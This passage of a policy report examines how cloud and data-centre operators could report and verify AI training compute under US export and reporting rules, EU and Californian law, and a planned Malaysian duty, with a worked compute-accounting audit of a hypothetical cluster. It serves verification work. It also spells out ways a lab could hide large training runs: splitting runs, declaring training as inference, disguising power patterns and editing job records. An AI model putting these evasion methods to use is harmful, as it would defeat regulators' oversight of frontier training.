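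A flag doesn't prove that a model learned anything either. Kimpson's detector also flagged runs that carried out every step of training and then discarded the updates. Conversely, a detector could miss reinforcement learning, in which a model may spend much of its training time generating answers. This work should look a lot like inference on the chips that do it, and none of the three studies lists it among the ordinary training it tested. So an operator that found only inference on its meters couldn't rule out that the lab was training a model.

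## What reporting rules ask and what an operator can answer

Governments that regulate AI computing have asked whether a cluster trained a model, how large the training run was, who the model was for, how the lab protects it and what it can do. An operator can answer some of these questions from its own records and estimate the answers to others. For the rest, it can only repeat what the lab tells it.

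### The US reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required two kinds of report to the Commerce Department. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to describe the work and how it secured that work. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harmful things. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

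The order counted a cluster as very large if it could in theory do 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold was roughly 101,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a draft rule that would have made both reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

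A company that rented out such a cluster could have filed the cluster report without asking its customer anything, but the report on the model required information from the lab. An operator can sometimes rule out on its own that a run passed 10²⁶ operations, because it can calculate an upper limit. Suppose flow records show 8,192 H100s working together for 30 days. At peak 16-bit speed they would do 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold, so the operator could truthfully report that the run stayed below it.

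For 50,000 H100s, the same calculation gives 1.3 × 10²⁶. But real programs run well below peak speed, and at 40% of peak the run would total only 5.1 × 10²⁵. The operator of a lab-managed cluster doesn't know that percentage, or how much the lab trained the same model at another company's site. It can therefore often rule out a run above the threshold but rarely confirm one.

A separate proposal put duties on operators directly. According to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), a law firm's summary, US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and determine whether foreign entities were using US data centres to train AI models. Each provider would also have needed a written programme for collecting, verifying and storing customers' details, and would have had to make its foreign resellers adopt one, according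 to another law firm, Crowell & Moring. Any operator can do that paperwork, but to find out who was training models, it would have had to ask its customers or measure their machines, and such measurements have the error rates described in the last section.

### Laws that bypass the operator

Most newer laws put the reporting duty on the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have similar laws. An operator has no duties under these laws unless it also develops models, as Microsoft and Google do.

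California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the operator of a large cluster to assess whether a customer intended to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's computing. Under such a law, CoreWeave could not have accepted its current contract with OpenAI, because the contract gives CoreWeave almost no power to suspend the service on its own judgement.

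The European Union's AI Act also regulates the developer, but the developer may need the operator's help to comply. The documentation for a general-purpose model has to include the computing used to train it, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A lab that rents its cluster doesn't have the readings from the electrical panels, so it can estimate the energy from its chip-hours or, preferably, ask the operator for the measured figure.

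### The 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for years it was unclear whether they could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly in the meantime.

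The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course in November 2026 with a licensing rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning it takes effect before the public has commented on it. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

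The duty also applies to operators. If a data centre starts serving a restricted company above the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. An operator at Abilene would have no obligations to BIS under this rule, whoever its customer was.

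#### The threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 758 H100s. The National Law Review also gives the threshold as 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five GB200 racks.

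A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of dedicated clusters. It needs about 1.1 megawatts at Meta's planning figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, while earlier BIS guidance, from May 2025, told suppliers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. It would do about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at peak speed, under 2% of the threshold in Biden's order.

An operator that supplies the machines can answer this part of the rule from its inventory and contracts. The threshold is based on the capacity a customer can access, so the operator doesn't need to know how busy the chips were or what they ran. On a lab-owned cluster, the operator may have only power readings to go on, but a tenant whose H100s draw well over a megawatt has almost certainly passed the threshold.

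#### Linked sites

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as separate sites that work as one system, dividing jobs and keeping copies of each other's data. The link can be digital rather than physical, and an operator knows how it has connected its own buildings.

An operator may not know what a customer has connected. Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s from each of two operators and uses its own software to run them as one pool. Each operator supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is under the reporting threshold, but the pool has 15.8 million. If the sites count as linked, both operators are over the threshold, and neither can tell from its own inventory. At most, each would see heavy traffic to an address outside its network.

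#### Who owns the customer

Suppliers are expected to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted places. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. An operator that won't answer therefore risks losing its supply of chips.

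The operator learns who owns a customer from company registers, contracts and the customer's own documents, because the machines don't show it. Its answer is only as accurate as those sources. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the requirement as covering control as well as ownership. Control is harder to check, because a lender or a dominant client might control a small cloud company without appearing in any register of its shareholders.

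BIS had asked for similar paperwork before. Its May 2025 guidance recommended that suppliers get a written statement from the data centre and check that the centre could run the equipment, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

#### Customers that train models for someone else

The hardest part for an operator is dealing with customers that are not restricted themselves. In the rule's preamble, BIS extends the control to a data centre whose customer trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to that company.

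An operator with flow records might establish that a customer is training a model, how many chips it uses and for how long, but the records would look the same whether the model was for a company in Shanghai or Copenhagen. A scheduler log might identify the client if the customer had named its account after it, but on a lab-managed cluster the operator doesn't have the log. The wording about providing models covers even more cases, because a lab that sells access to a chatbot may have a restricted company among thousands of users, and only the lab has the list of users.

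The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators get statements from customers about how the customers will use the chips, including for training. It also recommends contract terms that ban restricted use and resale and give the operator the right to audit the customer, suspend it or end the contract. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows how far a powerful customer can push against such terms. An operator can give its supplier a signed statement from the lab, but that statement is still the lab's own account of its work.

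An operator can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs, because BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). For a bare-metal operator, the likely signs are commercial, such as a reseller that won't name its clients or a payment from a company that isn't party to the contract.

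#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre may serve a restricted company without a licence if the computing is only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify, nor do recommenders that include a generative model.

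An operator could not establish this from capacity and contracts, because the same servers could run a recommender this month and a chatbot the next. The classifiers described in the last section try to separate training from inference, which is a different distinction. The operator would need to inspect the customer's programs regularly or take the customer's word for it.

The report that goes with the exemption is much easier to complete. It must contain the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks the reporting company carried out, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An operator can supply all of that without knowing what the programs do. BIS would get a useful list of companies to question, but little evidence that their systems qualify for the exemption.

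The exemption may not work as written. Katten points out that elsewhere in the preamble, BIS gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, a grace period they wouldn't need if they were exempt.

#### Older duties and legal doubts

BIS also claims that an older control, from 2023, already covered some rented computing. On its reading, a supplier has needed a licence since then if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing. The operator of a dedicated cluster with one customer can tell from the contract whether this applies. In a shared data centre, the operator would have to decide whether to measure each customer's share by the chips it reserved or by the work the chips did for it.

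Operators that already serve restricted companies above the new threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule may still change. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

### Duties built on facts about the building

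Malaysia appears to be planning a simpler duty. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This account is second-hand and only one sentence long. The duty's usefulness will depend on details such as how often data centres report and whether they give figures for each customer.

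A government can learn more from the chip count and the power draw together than from either alone. Ten thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts even when idle, so if a data centre declared that many but never drew more than 1 megawatt, they could not all be switched on there. Some might be in boxes or under repair, or somebody might have sent them to another country. The government could send an inspector to count them without needing to know what the chips were computing.

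A large power draw is weaker evidence, since cooling and older machines use electricity too. A site with 10,000 H100s should need roughly 14 megawatts at full load, plus cooling. If it drew 40 megawatts, the government would have good reason to ask what else was running.

The US rule creates a second set of shipping records. American-owned companies can import advanced chips into Malaysia and four other countries without a new licence if the supplier reports every transaction to BIS in monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If the two governments exchanged records, Malaysia could compare what its data centres declared with what the suppliers shipped.

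### Sorting the questions

The table sorts the main items by who could answer them on a lab-managed cluster.

| Who can answer | Item | Who asked for it | Limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Location and total computing power of a cluster | US order of 2023 | None, if the operator supplies the chips |
| Operator | Electricity use | Malaysia (planned) | Includes equipment other than chips |
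| Operator | Customer's identity and owners | US cloud proposal of 2024; remote-access rule | Depends on the customer's documents |
| Operator | Capacity each customer can use | Remote-access rule | Misses capacity rented elsewhere |
| Operator, by inference | Whether a customer trains models | US cloud proposal of 2024 | Classifiers make errors, and the contract may forbid them |
| Operator, by inference | Whether a run passed 10²⁶ operations | US order of 2023; California | Can often rule it out, rarely confirm it |
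| Operator, by inference | Energy used to train a model | EU | Needs the start and end of the run |
| Operator, by inference | Whether a customer has linked several sites | Remote-access rule | Sees only the traffic at its own end |
| Lab only | Plans for future training | US order of 2023 | The operator knows only what capacity the lab has ordered |
| Lab only | Results of safety tests | US order of 2023 | None of this reaches the operator |
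| Lab only | Who trains or uses models through the lab | Remote-access rule | The operator can pass on a signed statement |
| Lab only | Whether a system only makes recommendations | Remote-access rule | The same |

A complete answer about the security of a model's weights would need information from both companies. The operator knows who can enter the building and who holds the passwords to the management controllers, while the lab knows whether it has encrypted the weights and which employees can open them.

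The items an operator can report also depend on the arrangement. An operator with the scheduler's log can give the start and end of each run directly. The operator of a lab-owned cluster may not know how many chips the cluster has. BIS took some account of these differences in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and has now withdrawn. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS split its programme for approved data centres in two partly because different companies may own the site, own the chips, secure them and use them.

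### Operators as record keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest case for involving operators. It proposes that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Its central technical claim is that operators already hold most of the non-confidential information needed to establish the type of a customer's work (such as training or inference) and how much computing it used.

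The argument is strongest for record keeping. A lab that wanted to hide a large training run from a government would have to persuade the operator to falsify its records too, or find machines that no operator knew about. There are also far fewer operators than customers, so a government can supervise operators more easily.

The billing records that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts as partly in place show little about how a lab uses a dedicated cluster. Heim and colleagues' claim holds fairly well for a customer who rents chips by the hour from an operator that runs the host software. It holds much less well for the largest labs, whose operators often run nothing inside the machines. An operator could still learn a good deal from flow records and fast power meters, but it would have to start collecting that data, and some contracts forbid it from doing so.

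Labs object to that on confidentiality grounds, especially since the operator may also rent to their competitors. A law can override a confidentiality contract, but it can't prevent leaks. The more detail operators must record, the more useful the records are to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. A law could reduce the risk by requiring operators to keep only totals, such as the largest number of chips that worked together each day, and delete the rest.

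Cost is a weaker objection to reporting rules for dedicated clusters than for ordinary clouds, because checking who owns a few very large customers is cheap compared with the price of the chips. Checking is more expensive for a company with thousands of small customers, which under the remote-access rule must also ask about its customers' customers. Measuring workloads costs more than checking ownership because it requires faster meters, storage, and staff to investigate false alarms.

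Heim and colleagues also warn that a duty in one country may send customers to operators in another, and argue for international rules. If operators had to report what they see inside rented machines, a lab could also avoid the duty without moving abroad, by buying the machines itself and having the operator run only the building. The operator could still be required to report power use, but a duty to report chip counts or flow records would have to move to the lab.

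### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company began a review, which tested how much an operator can establish from its own records.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the review's first results in September 2025. He said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not accessed the customer's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

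This supports Heim and colleagues on an important point, because Microsoft found enough in ordinary records to act against a customer without opening the customer's files. But the records did not prompt the inquiry. Microsoft had them all along, and its earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its reporters had information that Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

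The records could show how much storage the customer used, where the storage was and which services the customer bought. They could not show that the stored files were phone calls, which the newspaper learned from its sources. An AI cluster operator's records would probably have the same limits. They might support a tip that a lab was training a model for a restricted company, for example by showing a large run during the weeks in question, but the tip itself would probably have to come from elsewhere.

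Microsoft also started with better evidence than many operators of dedicated clusters would have. Azure meters each service a customer uses, so its bills list storage separately from AI services, and Microsoft's staff had exchanged messages with the customer about its plans. CoreWeave's bills to OpenAI would mostly show reserved machines. Microsoft's terms also allowed it to switch the services off once it had reached a conclusion. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave might have had to keep the cluster running even if it had reached the same conclusion.

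## A worked report for one cluster

Suppose an operator must report each quarter on a cluster of 100,000 H100s that one lab uses. The regulator wants to know whether the lab used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law. This cluster is hypothetical, but most of the rates needed to fill in the report come from real clusters.

### How much computing fits into a quarter

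NVIDIA (2022) listed the H100's peak speed as about 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) 16-bit operations a second, slightly above the finished chip's 989 trillion. A 90-day quarter has about 7.8 million seconds, so 100,000 chips could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at the listed speed.

Training runs reach only part of that speed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for a pre-training run on 6,144 newer Nvidia chips. The chips worked at 21% of peak speed when the run was steady, and at 18% on average including the slow period after each restart. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article that relies on the news site The Information, puts SpaceX's Colossus cluster at about 11% and rival labs at about 40%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation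 RAND, consider about 50% common in training.

The table shows how many operations, in units of 10²⁶, the invented cluster would do in a quarter at each of these rates and at 35%, the rate used from here on.

| Share of peak speed | All 100,000 chips | 75,000 chips | 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 18% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 35% | 2.72 | 2.04 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 3.89 | 2.92 | 0.97 |

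At 11%, the lab couldn't pass the threshold even if it used every chip in one run. At 50%, a run on a quarter of the chips would almost reach it.

### One large run or four smaller ones

If the lab uses 75,000 chips for one run all quarter and the other 25,000 to serve users, the run reaches 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. If it trains four models on 25,000 chips each, each run reaches about 0.7 × 10²⁶, below the threshold. Either way the lab has used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, so the regulator can't tell from the total whether any run passed the threshold.

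Sometimes the number of runs is debatable. Reflection AI trained separate "expert" versions of Beam and then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. If four runs of 0.7 × 10²⁶ fed a single model, they would add up to 2.7 × 10²⁶. The European guidelines lean towards adding such work together. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards a model's total.

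A lab could also split a run on purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to structuring, or breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and says one cloud company could fairly easily spot a run spread over its own sites. That is plausible if the company can see its customers' jobs, but the operator of a lab-managed cluster would depend on flow records, which can mislead it if the parts of a run rarely communicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents with methods that need little communication. Four groups of chips in one building could use similar methods, exchanging results through shared storage every few hours, and would look like four separate jobs to someone reading only the fabric's records.

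### Three versions of the operator's report

In the quarter the operator must report, the lab ran four training jobs, each on 20,000 chips for about 83 days. It used other chips to serve users and run small experiments. The racks consumed 240 gigawatt-hours. The three tables below show the same report completed for each arrangement, on the generous assumption that the contract lets the operator keep and disclose its records. "Inferred" means the operator calculated the claim from a record and an assumption.

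**Operator-managed cluster**

| Claim | Record behind it | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster holds 100,000 H100s | Inventory of installed machines | Measured | Some chips may be in storage or disconnected |
| 205 million chip-hours were available | Repair tickets and health checks | Measured | Broken machines that nobody reported count as available |
| The racks used 240 gigawatt-hours | Panel meters | Measured | The figure includes switches and storage |
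| Four jobs held 20,000 chips each for 83 days | Scheduler log | Measured | One job can contain several programs, and several jobs can belong to one run |
| All four jobs were training | Chip counters | Inferred | Classifiers make errors, and some training looks like inference |
| Each job did about 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations | Chip-hours and an assumed 35% of peak | Inferred | A job that averaged over 69% of peak would have passed 10²⁶ |
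| The jobs trained four unrelated models | Lab's statement | Taken from the lab | The lab may have merged the models later |

This operator can answer most of the regulator's question. It knows how many chips each job held, and a job of this size would have to run exceptionally fast to pass the threshold. The operator still relies on the lab's claim that the four models are unrelated.

**Lab-managed cluster**

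| Claim | Record behind it | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster holds 100,000 H100s | Inventory of installed machines | Measured | Some chips may be in storage or disconnected |
| 205 million chip-hours were available | Repair tickets and the operator's own checks | Measured | The lab may have refused machines that the operator considered healthy |
| The racks used 240 gigawatt-hours | Panel meters | Measured | The figure includes switches and storage |
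| The lab did at most 7.4 × 10²⁶ operations | Available chip-hours at peak speed | Inferred | The limit doubles if the lab used 8-bit arithmetic |
| Four groups of 20,000 chips exchanged data for 83 days | Flow records | Inferred | Stray messages can join two jobs, and rare exchanges can hide one |
| The four groups were training | Regular power swings and traffic patterns | Inferred | Nobody has tested the power method on a real site |
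| No run passed 10²⁶ operations | Lab's statement | Taken from the lab | The operator doesn't know how fast the lab's programs ran |

Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, the operator would probably have to leave the two lines on the groups of chips out of the report. The report would then contain no evidence of how the lab divided the cluster, and its upper limit of 7.4 × 10²⁶ is too high to rule anything out.

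**Lab-owned cluster**

| Claim | Record behind it | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The racks used 240 gigawatt-hours | Panel meters | Measured | The figure includes switches and storage |
| The highest load was 126 megawatts | Panel meters | Measured | Averaging hides short peaks |
| That load would run 90,000 H100s at full power | Load divided by 1.4 kilowatts per chip | Inferred | More chips may have run at lower power |
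| The lab did at most 6 × 10²⁶ operations | Energy and the H100's peak speed | Inferred | Newer chips could have done about twice as much |
| The cluster holds 100,000 H100s | Lab's statement | Taken from the lab | The operator has no inventory to compare it with |
| The lab trained four models | Lab's statement | Taken from the lab | Power readings can't count the runs |

Here the operator can report only what an electricity company could. Its report could expose a large lie, such as a claim that the cluster held 10,000 H100s, but it can't show whether the cluster was used for one run or four.

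### Adding the lab's list of jobs

The lab can fill many of these gaps by signing a list of what it ran:

| Work | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Four training runs, 40 million each | 160 million |
| Serving users | 20 million |
| Small experiments | 10 million |
| Total | 190 million |

An auditor can then check whether the hours missing from the list could contain a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the general method compute accounting and expects it to take less than a year to develop. For this cluster it works as follows:

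1. Multiply the installed chips by the hours in the quarter. This gives 216 million chip-hours.
2. Subtract the hours when machines were out of service, 11 million according to the operator. This leaves 205 million.
3. Subtract the 190 million that the lab declares. This leaves 15 million.
4. Calculate the hours a forbidden run would need. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours even at peak speed.

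The 15 million undeclared hours are too few. They allow for 0.54 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed, and only 0.19 × 10²⁶ at 35% of peak.

The auditor should also check the 11 million hours in step 2, since an operator could report machines as broken while they were running. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a system with A100 and H100 chips, estimates that each server was available 99.5% of the time. Repairs that need new parts take longer, and the earlier IBM and Google rates suggest that up to 2.3% of machines may be out of service at once. Repairs would then explain between 1 and 5 million of the 11 million hours. The operator should be able to explain the rest with dated records, such as those of a data hall closed for maintenance. Even if it can't, the 11 million and 15 million hours total 26 million, which is still under 28 million.

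That margin applies only to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so 10²⁶ operations would take only 14 million chip-hours. The lab could fit them into the 15 million undeclared hours only by keeping the chips above 92% of their 8-bit peak throughout, which is very unlikely. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a benchmark run in an 8-bit mode on 768 H100s that reached about 22% of that peak. Still, the claim that the missing hours couldn't hold a large run "even at peak speed" should specify "in 16-bit arithmetic".

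Compute accounting gets weaker as clusters grow, because the threshold stays the same. If the lab's list at a site like Abilene left out the same share of chip-hours, about 7%, the missing hours would total 153 million in a quarter. At 35% of peak, those hours could supply nearly two runs of 10²⁶ operations.

### What the reconciliation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the lab has described its declared work truthfully. If the four training runs were actually one, that run would have used 160 million chip-hours and done 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations, and the sums above would be the same.

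Baker and colleagues propose a stricter version that doesn't accept the lab's hours as they stand. The lab declares the operations in each run, and the auditor works out how many chip-hours an efficient lab would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed share of peak)

Each of the four runs did 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the auditor assumes that an efficient lab reaches 50% of peak, each run should have taken 28 million chip-hours, but the lab declared 40 million per run. That leaves 48 million chip-hours unexplained across the four runs. Adding the 15 million undeclared chip-hours gives 63 million, enough for a hidden run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at 50% of peak.

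In this example the lab is honest, and its chips ran at 35%. The auditor could avoid the false alarm by assuming 35%, but a lab that secretly reached 50% would then have room to hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from similar jobs on similar clusters, or helping the lab become as efficient as the auditor assumes. An auditor could also re-run and time several short pieces from different points in each job, because speeds change during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes two long training jobs that became more efficient as they went on.

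The lab and the auditor also have to agree on what counts:

- *Lost hours.* Reflection AI's pre-training run lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that counted towards the final model. The rest included 103 recoveries and 1.7 days when Reflection AI used the cluster for something else. If the lab in the example left out the time its jobs lost, its list would fall well short of 190 million hours, and the missing hours might look suspicious.
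- *Repeated operations.* Chips often recalculate intermediate results during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations whose chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵. With that much repetition, a declared run of 0.7 × 10²⁶ would involve slightly over 10²⁶.
- *Reinforcement learning.* During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips for inference for every chip that updated the model. A lab could list most of such a run under "inference" and believe that it was telling the truth.

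The calculation also assumes that no run spans two quarters, which is often false for large models. ByteDance's longer job took three months, so it would fit inside one quarter only if it started on the first day. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days for a model with 40 billion parameters, which would span at least three quarters. In the invented cluster, a run on 25,000 chips for 180 days would reach 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations but add only 0.7 × 10²⁶ to each quarterly report. The lab's list should therefore include a permanent name, a start date and a running total for each run. Job numbers can't identify a run reliably, because they change when a lab resubmits a job by hand, as Salamandra's team did after every error.

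The regulator would also need lists from every other site the lab uses, since this operator's records can't show work done there.

### Closing the remaining gap

The 15 million undeclared hours are a small problem compared with the 190 million declared ones, which the auditor has so far accepted on the lab's word. Three of the four remedies in the table add technical evidence, and the fourth relies on people.

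| Remedy | What it adds | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records shared with an auditor | Chips, times, users and commands for each run | Low, since the records usually exist | The lab's research plans |
| Attestation | Proof that the chips are genuine; with built-in meters, a signed count of their work | High, because it may require new chips | Little, if the chips sign only totals |
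| Independent meters | Power readings that neither company can edit | Low for the whole site, high for each server | When the cluster was busy |
| Staff interviews | Whether the runs belonged to one project | Low | Whatever the staff know, unless the parties limit the questions |

*Job records* address the main weakness because they link chips to runs. Labs that sell models in Europe should already have some. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers must document how they estimated the computing used in training, either by tracking chips or by calculating from the model's design. The auditor could read the records at the lab's office and take away only a digest, which would reveal any later change to the records.

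The auditor also wouldn't need to read everything. Konishi and colleagues studied 800 H100s that a single project used to develop language models, and found that a few large jobs used most of the chip time, although there were far more small jobs. The lab could therefore show the auditor its largest runs in full and give only totals for small experiments. The records would still come from the lab, and a dishonest lab could edit them before taking the digest.

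*Attestation* guards against that kind of editing, but it currently proves mostly which firmware a chip runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with meters that count activity and a private key that signs the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes more detailed "receipts", which would record what data a piece of work used and how the chips processed it. An auditor could trace the receipts back from a finished model to find out whether four runs had contributed to it. The proposal leaves some problems open, such as how to stop a lab from hiding the results of other computing in its supposed training data. Baker and colleagues rate on-chip methods as the most revealing, but warn that labs may have to replace insecure chips. For a cluster that already has 100,000 H100s, that could cost more than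 everything else in the table combined.

*Independent meters* help catch undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on each server's power supply to count active chip-hours. The invented cluster has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, so it would need 12,500 sealed meters. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few ordinary meters could cover the whole site for much less.

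A fast site meter can also detect training that a lab has declared as inference, and such training is hard to disguise. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding it, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. This method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small real training runs, it increased the computing needed for an equally good model by 93–267%. At that rate, a lab would need 54–102 million chip-hours at peak speed to hide the equivalent of an ordinary 10²⁶ run, far more than the 15 million missing from its list. But the site meter would add little here, because the lab has already declared four training runs.

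Staff interviews may be the easiest way to learn whether the four runs were really one. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and that researchers who worked on a declared run could notice if it were described falsely. They also caution that a company might divide the work so that few employees know enough to notice, or rely on employees' loyalty.

For this cluster, the auditor should start with the job records and a few interviews. Server-level meters would be worth their cost mainly if the undeclared hours came close to 28 million or the auditor had reason to think the lab had altered its records. The auditor can leave attestation until the next generation of chips, except as a check on the inventory.

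### Warning signs in a weak report

- *The chip-hours have no label.* Reserved, available and busy hours can differ widely. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored 319 chips at a university and found that half of the jobs used less than 5% of the chips' computing units on average.
- *The repair log is very short.* *L4* (2025) cites 466 failures in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 4,700 in a quarter. Even if restarts fixed three-quarters of them, more than a thousand would remain.
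- *Every installed chip was available all quarter.* The operator has probably copied its inventory instead of measuring anything.
- *The report gives operations but no share of peak speed.* The same chip-hours can be well below the threshold or well above it.
- *Several runs of the same size start and stop together.* They may be a normal set of experiments, but the auditor should ask whether the lab merged the results.
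- *Runs have no start dates or totals from earlier quarters.* A long run can stay below the threshold in every report.
- *The operator repeats the lab's claims without attribution.* A sentence such as "no large model was trained" needs the name of the company that knows it.
- *The records have unexplained gaps.* The auditor should find out who could delete entries from the scheduler log, and whether power readings exist for the missing hours.
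- *The "inference" servers exchange a lot of data with the training servers.* They may be generating answers for reinforcement learning, and their hours may belong to a training run.
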